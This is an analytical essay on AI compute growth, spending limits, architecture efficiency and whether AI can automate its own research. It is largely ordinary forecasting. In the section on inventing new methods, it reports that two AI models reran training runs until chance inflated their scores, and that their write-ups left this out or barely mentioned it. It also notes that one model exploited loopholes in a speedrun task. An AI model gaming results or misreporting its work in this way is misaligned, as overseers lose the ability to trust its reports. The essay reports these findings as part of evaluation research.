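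A more radical option is to replace attention with a modern recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that chips can train in parallel, using 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Training took up to 8.5×10^22 FLOP per model. For the same compute, xLSTM had the lower loss at every scale tested. This is much better evidence than earlier comparisons with the plain LSTM, which did worse as compute grew.

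The advantage is probably modest. When compute was used optimally, models of the same size had about the same loss in either design, and xLSTM did better because it left more compute for a larger model. The texts were 8,192 tokens long. At that length, attention adds at most about a quarter to the arithmetic of a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, and less in wider networks. Removing it should therefore give a gain of about 1.25× or less at that size, and a large gain only for much longer texts. Beck and colleagues also compared xLSTM with the 2023 Llama 2 design rather than with newer Transformers, and some of them work for the company that develops xLSTM.

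Recurrent networks also have a disadvantage on long texts. Their running summary stays the same size however long the text is, so they have to discard details that may be needed to answer a later question, whereas attention lets a model look up any earlier token.

Most recent designs therefore combine full attention with methods that need less computation. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), models such as Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers either process only nearby tokens or keep a running summary of earlier ones. The best-known designs without any attention have stayed below 15 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

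Keeping full attention in only a quarter of the layers would cut the arithmetic in Meta's 405-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 2.7 for a text of a million tokens, if attention in the other layers took almost no computation. For Llama 3 70B and a text of 8,192 tokens, the saving would be less than 10%.

Removing the last full-attention layers looks difficult. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) finds that a hybrid's ability to use long texts comes mainly from its full-attention layers, though it tested only models under a billion parameters. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. When a task requires several lookups, each depending on the last, even exponentially many layers of one type that takes less compute hardly make up for missing full-attention layers. The proof concerns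 the worst case, and ordinary text may rarely require such long chains of lookups.

### Is there a ceiling for present designs?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year and might keep doing so until at least the end of the decade. They think models could get around a shortage of text by learning from their own experience, in simulations and in the real world. But they consider it just as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, and they list new paradigms as a separate route to more capable AI.

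They also attribute most of the past efficiency gains to many small improvements. But in the ablation experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, two large changes accounted for most of the gain. If small improvements were responsible, progress should continue as long as people keep working on it, but if rare breakthroughs were, future progress depends on when the next one comes.

LeCun has argued for years that models that write one token after another are a dead end. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

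P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. LeCun instead proposes a system that learns, largely from video, to predict abstract descriptions of the world and uses them to plan.

Results from 2026 count strongly against this argument. In one example listed by Genewein and colleagues, an AI system translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. At ten tokens per line, that is 5 million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, the system would have had an even chance of success only if it averaged no more than one fatal error per 7 million tokens. More likely, most errors aren't fatal, because a model can run its code, see what fails and fix it. The same list includes an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow, so the successes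 aren't limited to routine work.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, made a different case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He expects current methods to keep improving and then stall, because models generalise far worse than people do, and he says the field has to return from an age of scaling to an age of research. The achievements of 2026 show what models can do after enormous amounts of training, so they don't refute his complaint, which is about how much training models need. The BabyLM results support the complaint, at least for grammar. It is less clear whether the complaint implies a ceiling, since a model that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if compute and data keep growing.

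Steven Byrnes stresses that engineering gains have hard limits, such as full utilisation and one-bit numbers. Going from Meta's 40% utilisation to 100% would speed up training 2.5-fold, and shorter numbers might speed it up a further 2- to 4-fold. Together these gains come to one order of magnitude at most, so nearly all of the 7 to 13 orders of magnitude in the updated estimate would have to come from better learning methods and better data. Core methods alone, improving at the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates, would take about 29 years to close the gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude to human learning.

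Byrnes places this in an older debate. One side holds that researchers quickly get close to the best an approach can do with the available data and hardware. The other holds that every approach leaves room for a long series of improvements worth several orders of magnitude in total. Byrnes reads the history of language models as support for the first view, and expects a future kind of AI that can learn without a large amount of training data and with very little compute.

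Reasoning models are a problem for the first view. They appeared seven years after the Transformer and were built from existing Transformers, yet they brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests for little extra training compute. Byrnes counts such training as a new ability rather than an efficiency gain, which keeps the estimate for core methods low. The distinction matters less when estimating how much more present designs can improve, because the gain was large and few people had predicted its size from the earlier trend.

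## What happens to AI progress if spending on compute slows?

If spending on the largest training runs stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 2× to 4.5× a year instead of 15×, assuming that software now improves 3× a year. Growth would slow this much because most growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets, and some software progress also depends on growing compute. Spending was still rising fast in late 2026, but the leading laboratories are adding compute faster than the world's supply grows. They probably can't keep that up for much more than five years.

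### How much of the growth is money?

According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute grows 5× a year, while training costs grow 3.5× and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. Spending adds 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and better chips add 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute.

Spending's exact share of the growth in training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for annual growth, and there is little public data on closed models since early 2025. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs, including chips, other equipment, energy and staff, had grown only 2.4× a year since 2016. With chips improving 1.5× a year, spending would account for about two thirds of the growth in compute.

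The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests spending on chips grows about 1.7× a year.

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales because even the largest training run uses a small part of the world's chips. The largest known run when Epoch AI published its interval was xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. At the speed Meta measured for Llama 3, they could have done that much computation in 22 hours. A developer can therefore scale up faster than the industry by getting a larger share of the chips, using more of its chips for training, or training for longer.

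Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the total at the end of that year. If both labs' compute grew 4× a year and the world's total kept tripling, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 40% after 2.5 years and over 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply.

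### What could limit further growth?

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it expects more than 10 GW in 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe and AI, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and 370 GW by 2031. In that forecast, annual growth falls from 2.2× now to 1.25×. These figures are for power, so compute would grow somewhat faster as chips do more work per watt.

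The starting point may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s would draw just over 10 GW, not counting the power used by the rest of the server hardware and the buildings.

Europe 2031 expects the main limit to be EUV machines rather than electricity. These machines print the finest patterns on chips. It estimates that half the output of the roughly 700 machines expected by 2031 could supply 390–430 GW of AI chips.

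High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are scarcer than advanced logic chips for now. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. AI companies can therefore still get more logic chips by outbidding phone and computer makers, while more memory and packaging require new factories. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory has since become more of a burden, and Epoch AI reports that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

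Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they build in steps and wait to see what each step earns, and the wait gets longer as the steps get larger.

| A laboratory's investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
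| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Builders sometimes work much faster, as xAI did when it finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

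Spending on compute has not slowed so far. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2× a year, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. The largest single sites are growing more slowly. The biggest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have 3.7 million at one site by January 2028, growth of about 2.2× a year. If training runs keep growing 5× a year, they will have to last longer or spread over several sites.

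Large cloud companies used to pay for data centres from their own cash. Epoch AI estimates that their capital spending is growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23% (The Next Web, 2026). Spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The companies are still very profitable, but they now need outside money to keep expanding at this rate.

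So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Broadcom or Google guarantees most of the debt, and both companies profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. On the debt for chips, investors accepted 5.75% interest for most of the guaranteed part and wanted 8.5% for the unguaranteed part, which is also repaid last.

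Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google would be less reassuring in a general downturn, because both companies would be losing AI business just as lenders called on them to pay. But The Information describes capital as already the main bottleneck, citing an estimate that meeting demand in 2030 could take almost $7 trillion.

### A projection with flat spending

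Suppose that software improves 3× a year, the usual estimate for pre-training, and chips improve 1.5× a year per dollar. Training compute now grows 5× a year, so effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year. If spending on the largest training runs stayed flat, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and effective compute would grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5× a year. If frontier developers only stopped increasing their share of the world's chips, training compute would grow about 2.5× a year, and effective compute about 2.5 × 3 = 7.5×.

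These figures assume that software keeps its pace, but scale-dependent gains would shrink. On a log scale, growth of 1.5× is only a quarter as fast as growth of 5×, so the part of software progress that comes from larger training runs would also fall to a quarter. If that part makes up a share s of the total, flat spending leaves a yearly software gain of

3^(1 − 0.75s)

For s = 0.5, this is about 2×. The table gives the resulting growth in effective compute.

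| Share of software progress that depends on growing compute | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year (flat spending) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15× | 7.5× | 4.5× |
| Half | 15× | 5.9× | 3.0× |
| 88% | 15× | 4.9× | 2.2× |
| All | 15× | 4.7× | 2.0× |

The LSTM and Transformer experiments gave the 88% share for 2012 to 2023. That is probably too high for a forecast, because it includes the arrival of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which each happened only once. Counting only the measured difference in how the two designs scale lowers the share to a little over half. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.6 years at 15× a year, 4.6 years at 4.5× and about 10 years at 2×.

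The last row also describes a different mechanism. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so less growth in compute means fewer discoveries. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from economics:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the software and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For software to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of software. Today's rates give a λ/β of about 0.68, and flat spending would cut software progress from 3× to 1.3× a year.

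This model probably overstates the effect. Compute is its only input to research, so it leaves out the work of human researchers and AI systems. It also assumes that experiments and training runs slow down together, but a laboratory with a fixed budget could move compute from training to experiments.

The projection is also sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software improves 10× a year, counting gains from post-training, and none of that improvement depends on scale, flat spending would reduce growth in effective compute from 50× to 15× a year.

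### Does scaling require repeated efficiency doublings?

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the scaling law. Lu separates the computation a model needs in principle from the energy used to perform it. Each further reduction in loss takes disproportionately more computation. If the energy available each year is fixed, developers can supply it only by getting more computation from each joule, through better chips, lower-precision numbers, better network designs and higher utilisation.

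Lu assumes that efficiency doubles b times a year and adds up the compute that a constant supply of energy provides over t years. Relative to the first year's rate, this is

C(t) = 1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b ln 2)

The reducible part of the loss then falls as C^−0.063. These are the results after ten years:

| Efficiency doubles | Compute | Fall in reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 11× | 14% |
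| Every two years, as in Moore's law | 90× | 25% |
| Every year | 1,480× | 37% |

Efficiency matters a lot when resources are fixed, but the size of the benefit depends on the exponent. The corrected Chinchilla constants imply an exponent of 0.178 instead of 0.063, and the second row would then show a fall of 55%. The formula also overstates the benefit because it treats ten years of compute as one continuous training run, when developers often start again with a new model.

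To say that AI progress "requires" efficiency doublings is too strong for the recent past. Since 2020, developers have scaled up mainly by spending more, and Lu accepts that larger clusters and power supplies can contribute. The argument applies fully only once budgets stop growing. Even then, the fact that progress needs efficiency doublings is not evidence that engineers will find them.

### Will growth slow around 2030?

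Some earlier warnings of a slowdown in compute growth were premature. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that one might already have begun because training was expensive and chips were scarce, but training compute has grown about 5× a year since then.

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimated that the compute of frontier training systems was growing 3.55× a year while their cost grew 2.35×. At that pace, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought investors would refuse to pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If they refused, compute would grow only 1.4× a year, as chips got cheaper. The 2,000-fold increase expected from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. Nesov also expected developers to run out of natural text at about the same time as the slowdown.

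One commenter pointed out that progress lags behind compute, so a slowdown in 2029 might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032. The same commenter expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would make data centres that use its chips 30–60% cheaper. Nesov calculated that a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expected chip factories to keep expanding, and put growth at 1.56× a year.

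Nesov's 22-year figure also counts only physical compute. If spending stayed flat and software improved 3× a year, effective compute would grow 2,000-fold in about five years. If all software progress depended on growing compute, the same growth would take 11 years.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, to forecast what AI agents will be able to do. In their model, agents that complete month-long software tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. To test the model, they looked at two families of AI models and found that the length of tasks the AI models could complete rose roughly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top.

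Epoch AI's *AI 2030* instead argues that the trends in compute, investment, chips and energy can all continue to 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is one of the likelier things to break them. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* expects clusters costing over $100 billion and training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by then. Reaching that scale from Grok 4 would take growth in training compute of about 3× a year, so even this forecast allows for some slowdown from the current 5×.

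Compute growth at the recent pace looks much harder after 2030. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, growing their compute 4× a year would require the whole industry to increase its spending about 2.7× a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy, but it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly otherwise. At its estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, constant spending of $1 trillion a year would still build about 26 GW of new data centres each year.

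Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least 4× a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years. The later years of that forecast are doubtful, because small models have improved partly by learning from large ones, which would then be improving more slowly.

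## Can AI find the remaining efficiency gains itself?

AI already finds small efficiency gains when a computer can score the result, but in published tests from 2026 it could not yet match the people who invent new training methods. If it learns to, better software would let AI do more research, which would produce still better software. The best estimate puts this loop almost exactly at the threshold for continued acceleration on a fixed number of chips.

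### Gains that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and error. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go back to Gemini as examples for the next round. Google reported several results from its own systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.
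- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made that operation 23% faster in Gemini's training and shortened the training by 1%.
- FlashAttention ran up to 32.5% faster on GPUs.
- A circuit in a future TPU lost some unnecessary bits, although standard design software later found the same improvement.

The second result is another case of Amdahl's law. Making the operation 23% faster saved only 1% of the total time, so the operation must have taken up about 5% of that time. Software that improves 3× a year gains 1% about every three days, so savings of this size matter only if AI can find a great many of them. AI can at least search quickly. Google said AlphaEvolve tuned such operations in days, compared with weeks or months for engineers.

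More recent models have also beaten human records in small contests. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), three models tried to shorten the time one A100 takes to train an image network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Claude Fable 5 beat the record, while the older models only tuned the existing solution. Fable was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the task. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

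### The dispute over chip layout

Google has used AI to lay out chips for years, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* a program that places a chip's large blocks one at a time and is trained with rewards for short wires and little crowding. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

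A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023. A commercial program usually gave better layouts, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, which the method depends on, and had used far less compute. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper again and let it stand in 2024, with an addendum.

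Google has used the program, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of TPUs, so it is good enough for real products. But the measured benefit is modest. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts for the sixth generation had wires about 6% shorter than layouts by Google's engineers. If wires used half of a chip's energy, that would cut the chip's energy use by about 3%.

### Can AI invent a new method?

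AlphaEvolve and the contest entries had a clear number to improve and a working program to start from. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method or could use the internet.

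On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its version also made training much slower. The figure was 15% if we count only the legitimate part of its work and compare scores after equal training time. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their logs contain statements that this would inflate the results. If a method that gives no improvement scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out, so people had to check everything.

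Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still couldn't match the paper, even though they had probably seen it during training. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. But the comparison was demanding because it used one method that had succeeded, and many human attempts to invent a training method also fail.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors review the papers the agents wrote. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, rarely changed direction afterwards, and spent less than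 half of their $3,000 budgets. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, and two papers are a small sample.

### How much research does AI already do?

AI can speed up research without inventing anything. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to *AI's role in building AI surging?* in Mint. Claude was at least a close collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

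IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's contribution. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, so Anthropic was relying on its own model to judge that model's work.

If the tasks Claude led, a 26% share, took no human time and the other tasks took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much research, rather than 1.26 times. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

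Other evidence also points to a real but limited effect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which they added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

### When does the feedback loop accelerate?

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run more AI researchers whenever its software gets more efficient. Those researchers can then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more research than the last.

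The returns parameter, r, combines the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

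2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice as large finishes it in 71% of the time the last one took. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so even a workforce twice as large takes twice as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns, r | First three doublings (months) | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
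| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11 | 8 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. But values just above 1 make little difference for years, so how far r exceeds 1 matters more than whether it does. With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible, so the returns would have to fall at some point as software approached its limits.

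### Tadepalli's estimate

Tadepalli estimated the returns to research effort by comparing its growth with that of efficiency. Efficiency at a fixed task rose about 2.5× a year, or 0.92 on a natural log scale. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4× a year, or 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Other published estimates range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

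On this measure, the loop can accelerate only if software improves by more than 2.4× a year. A rate of 1.7× would give returns of about 0.6, 3× would give 1.3, and 10× would give 2.7. All of these rates have some support, although the 10× rate is for training rather than inference.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must also learn new tasks, because many copies of a model can't make up for tasks that the model can't do. Those tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

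Tadepalli measures this second kind of progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days. If longer tasks are simply harder, and research work has the same mix of task lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The human share falls to 40% of its starting level after one doubling, 16% after two and 7% after three. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software and the rest to more compute. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

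Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are weak and come from different periods. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Both returns exceeded 1 in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli's high figure for capability returns depends on the assumption that a task's length measures its difficulty. In the tests of open-ended research, agents failed mainly because of poor judgement, and they stopped with time and money to spare. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than the length of tasks it can complete, the figure is too high.

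*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different method and reaches a somewhat more sceptical result. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model abilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. The paper also warns that AI might improve quickly at tasks with clear scores, such as making code faster, without improving as much at other tasks.

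### Would research run out of compute?

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. Testing their ideas also takes compute, and if experiments are the bottleneck, extra researchers mostly wait for results.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to estimate how well research labour can replace compute for experiments. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, labour replaces compute easily, so the loop of AI improving AI could accelerate without more chips. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and in that version labour can hardly replace compute at all.

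One reply to the objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a small test model takes a third as much compute as before, the same chips can run three times as many tests. AI might also get better at choosing which experiments to run. Neither would help much if the tests that matter have to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, because a laboratory can run only a few tests of that size.

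Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than its research staff. Measuring research effort by compute instead of staff would lower Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.66. The right measure is probably a mixture of the two, so 1.07 looks somewhat high on these grounds.

A related objection is that the efficiency gains may need larger training runs. In the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, most of the gain grew with compute. The rest was only about 1.1× a year, which by itself would put the returns at about 0.1. But that evidence comes mainly from small models. A more moderate assumption is that half of Tadepalli's 2.5×, measured on a log scale, depends on growing compute. The returns would still be only about 0.5, so even a weak form of this objection is serious.

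### Can a million researchers work at once?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the difficulty of doing research in parallel could slow progress even if compute were plentiful. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work discover no more than one team would.

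Some steps also have to happen in order. If an idea needs ten week-long rounds of experiments, it takes ten weeks no matter how many agents plan them. Agents can't avoid this by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many. For example, a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

At any time, therefore, only a limited number of researchers can work usefully in parallel. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, can raise that limit. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast it rises:

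- If the limit keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the usual condition for acceleration still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates more gradually.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation makes progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

Trammell accepts that AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. They can share code and results immediately, and a new copy needs no training. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were already working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. But Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to produce one large jump in how many can work together, after which further improvements would themselves require research. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots.

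AI could also speed up research if each copy became better at judging which ideas are worth trying. That would help even if running more copies did not.

Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the NanoGPT training run more efficient. Prime Intellect has already set agents to work on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps. The agents start from a run of 3,290 steps, and people claim to have reached 2,600. Repeating the test with different numbers of agents would show when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

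### The slower loop through chips

AI can also help design better chips, which would then run more AI. This loop is slower than the software loop. A laboratory can start using a faster program within days, but a new chip usually takes two to three years to develop, and a new chip factory takes four to five years.

AI may shorten chip design considerably. Google's first TPU took only 15 months, even without today's models. But factories still need months to make each batch of chips, and companies have to build more EUV machines and memory plants before they can make many more chips.

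At the recent rate of 1.49× a year, chip performance per dollar would rise about 54-fold in ten years. For it to rise 1,000-fold in that time, with a new generation every two years, each generation would have to offer four times the performance per dollar of the last, instead of 2.2 times. AI would therefore have to make chips improve about 1.7 times as fast on a log scale, while the gains from shorter numbers and matrix instructions are running out.

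The two loops also interact, since more chips would allow more experiments, which could remove the main obstacle to the software loop. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could speed up software progress for a while on existing chips, but the later pace would depend on how quickly factories can deliver new ones.
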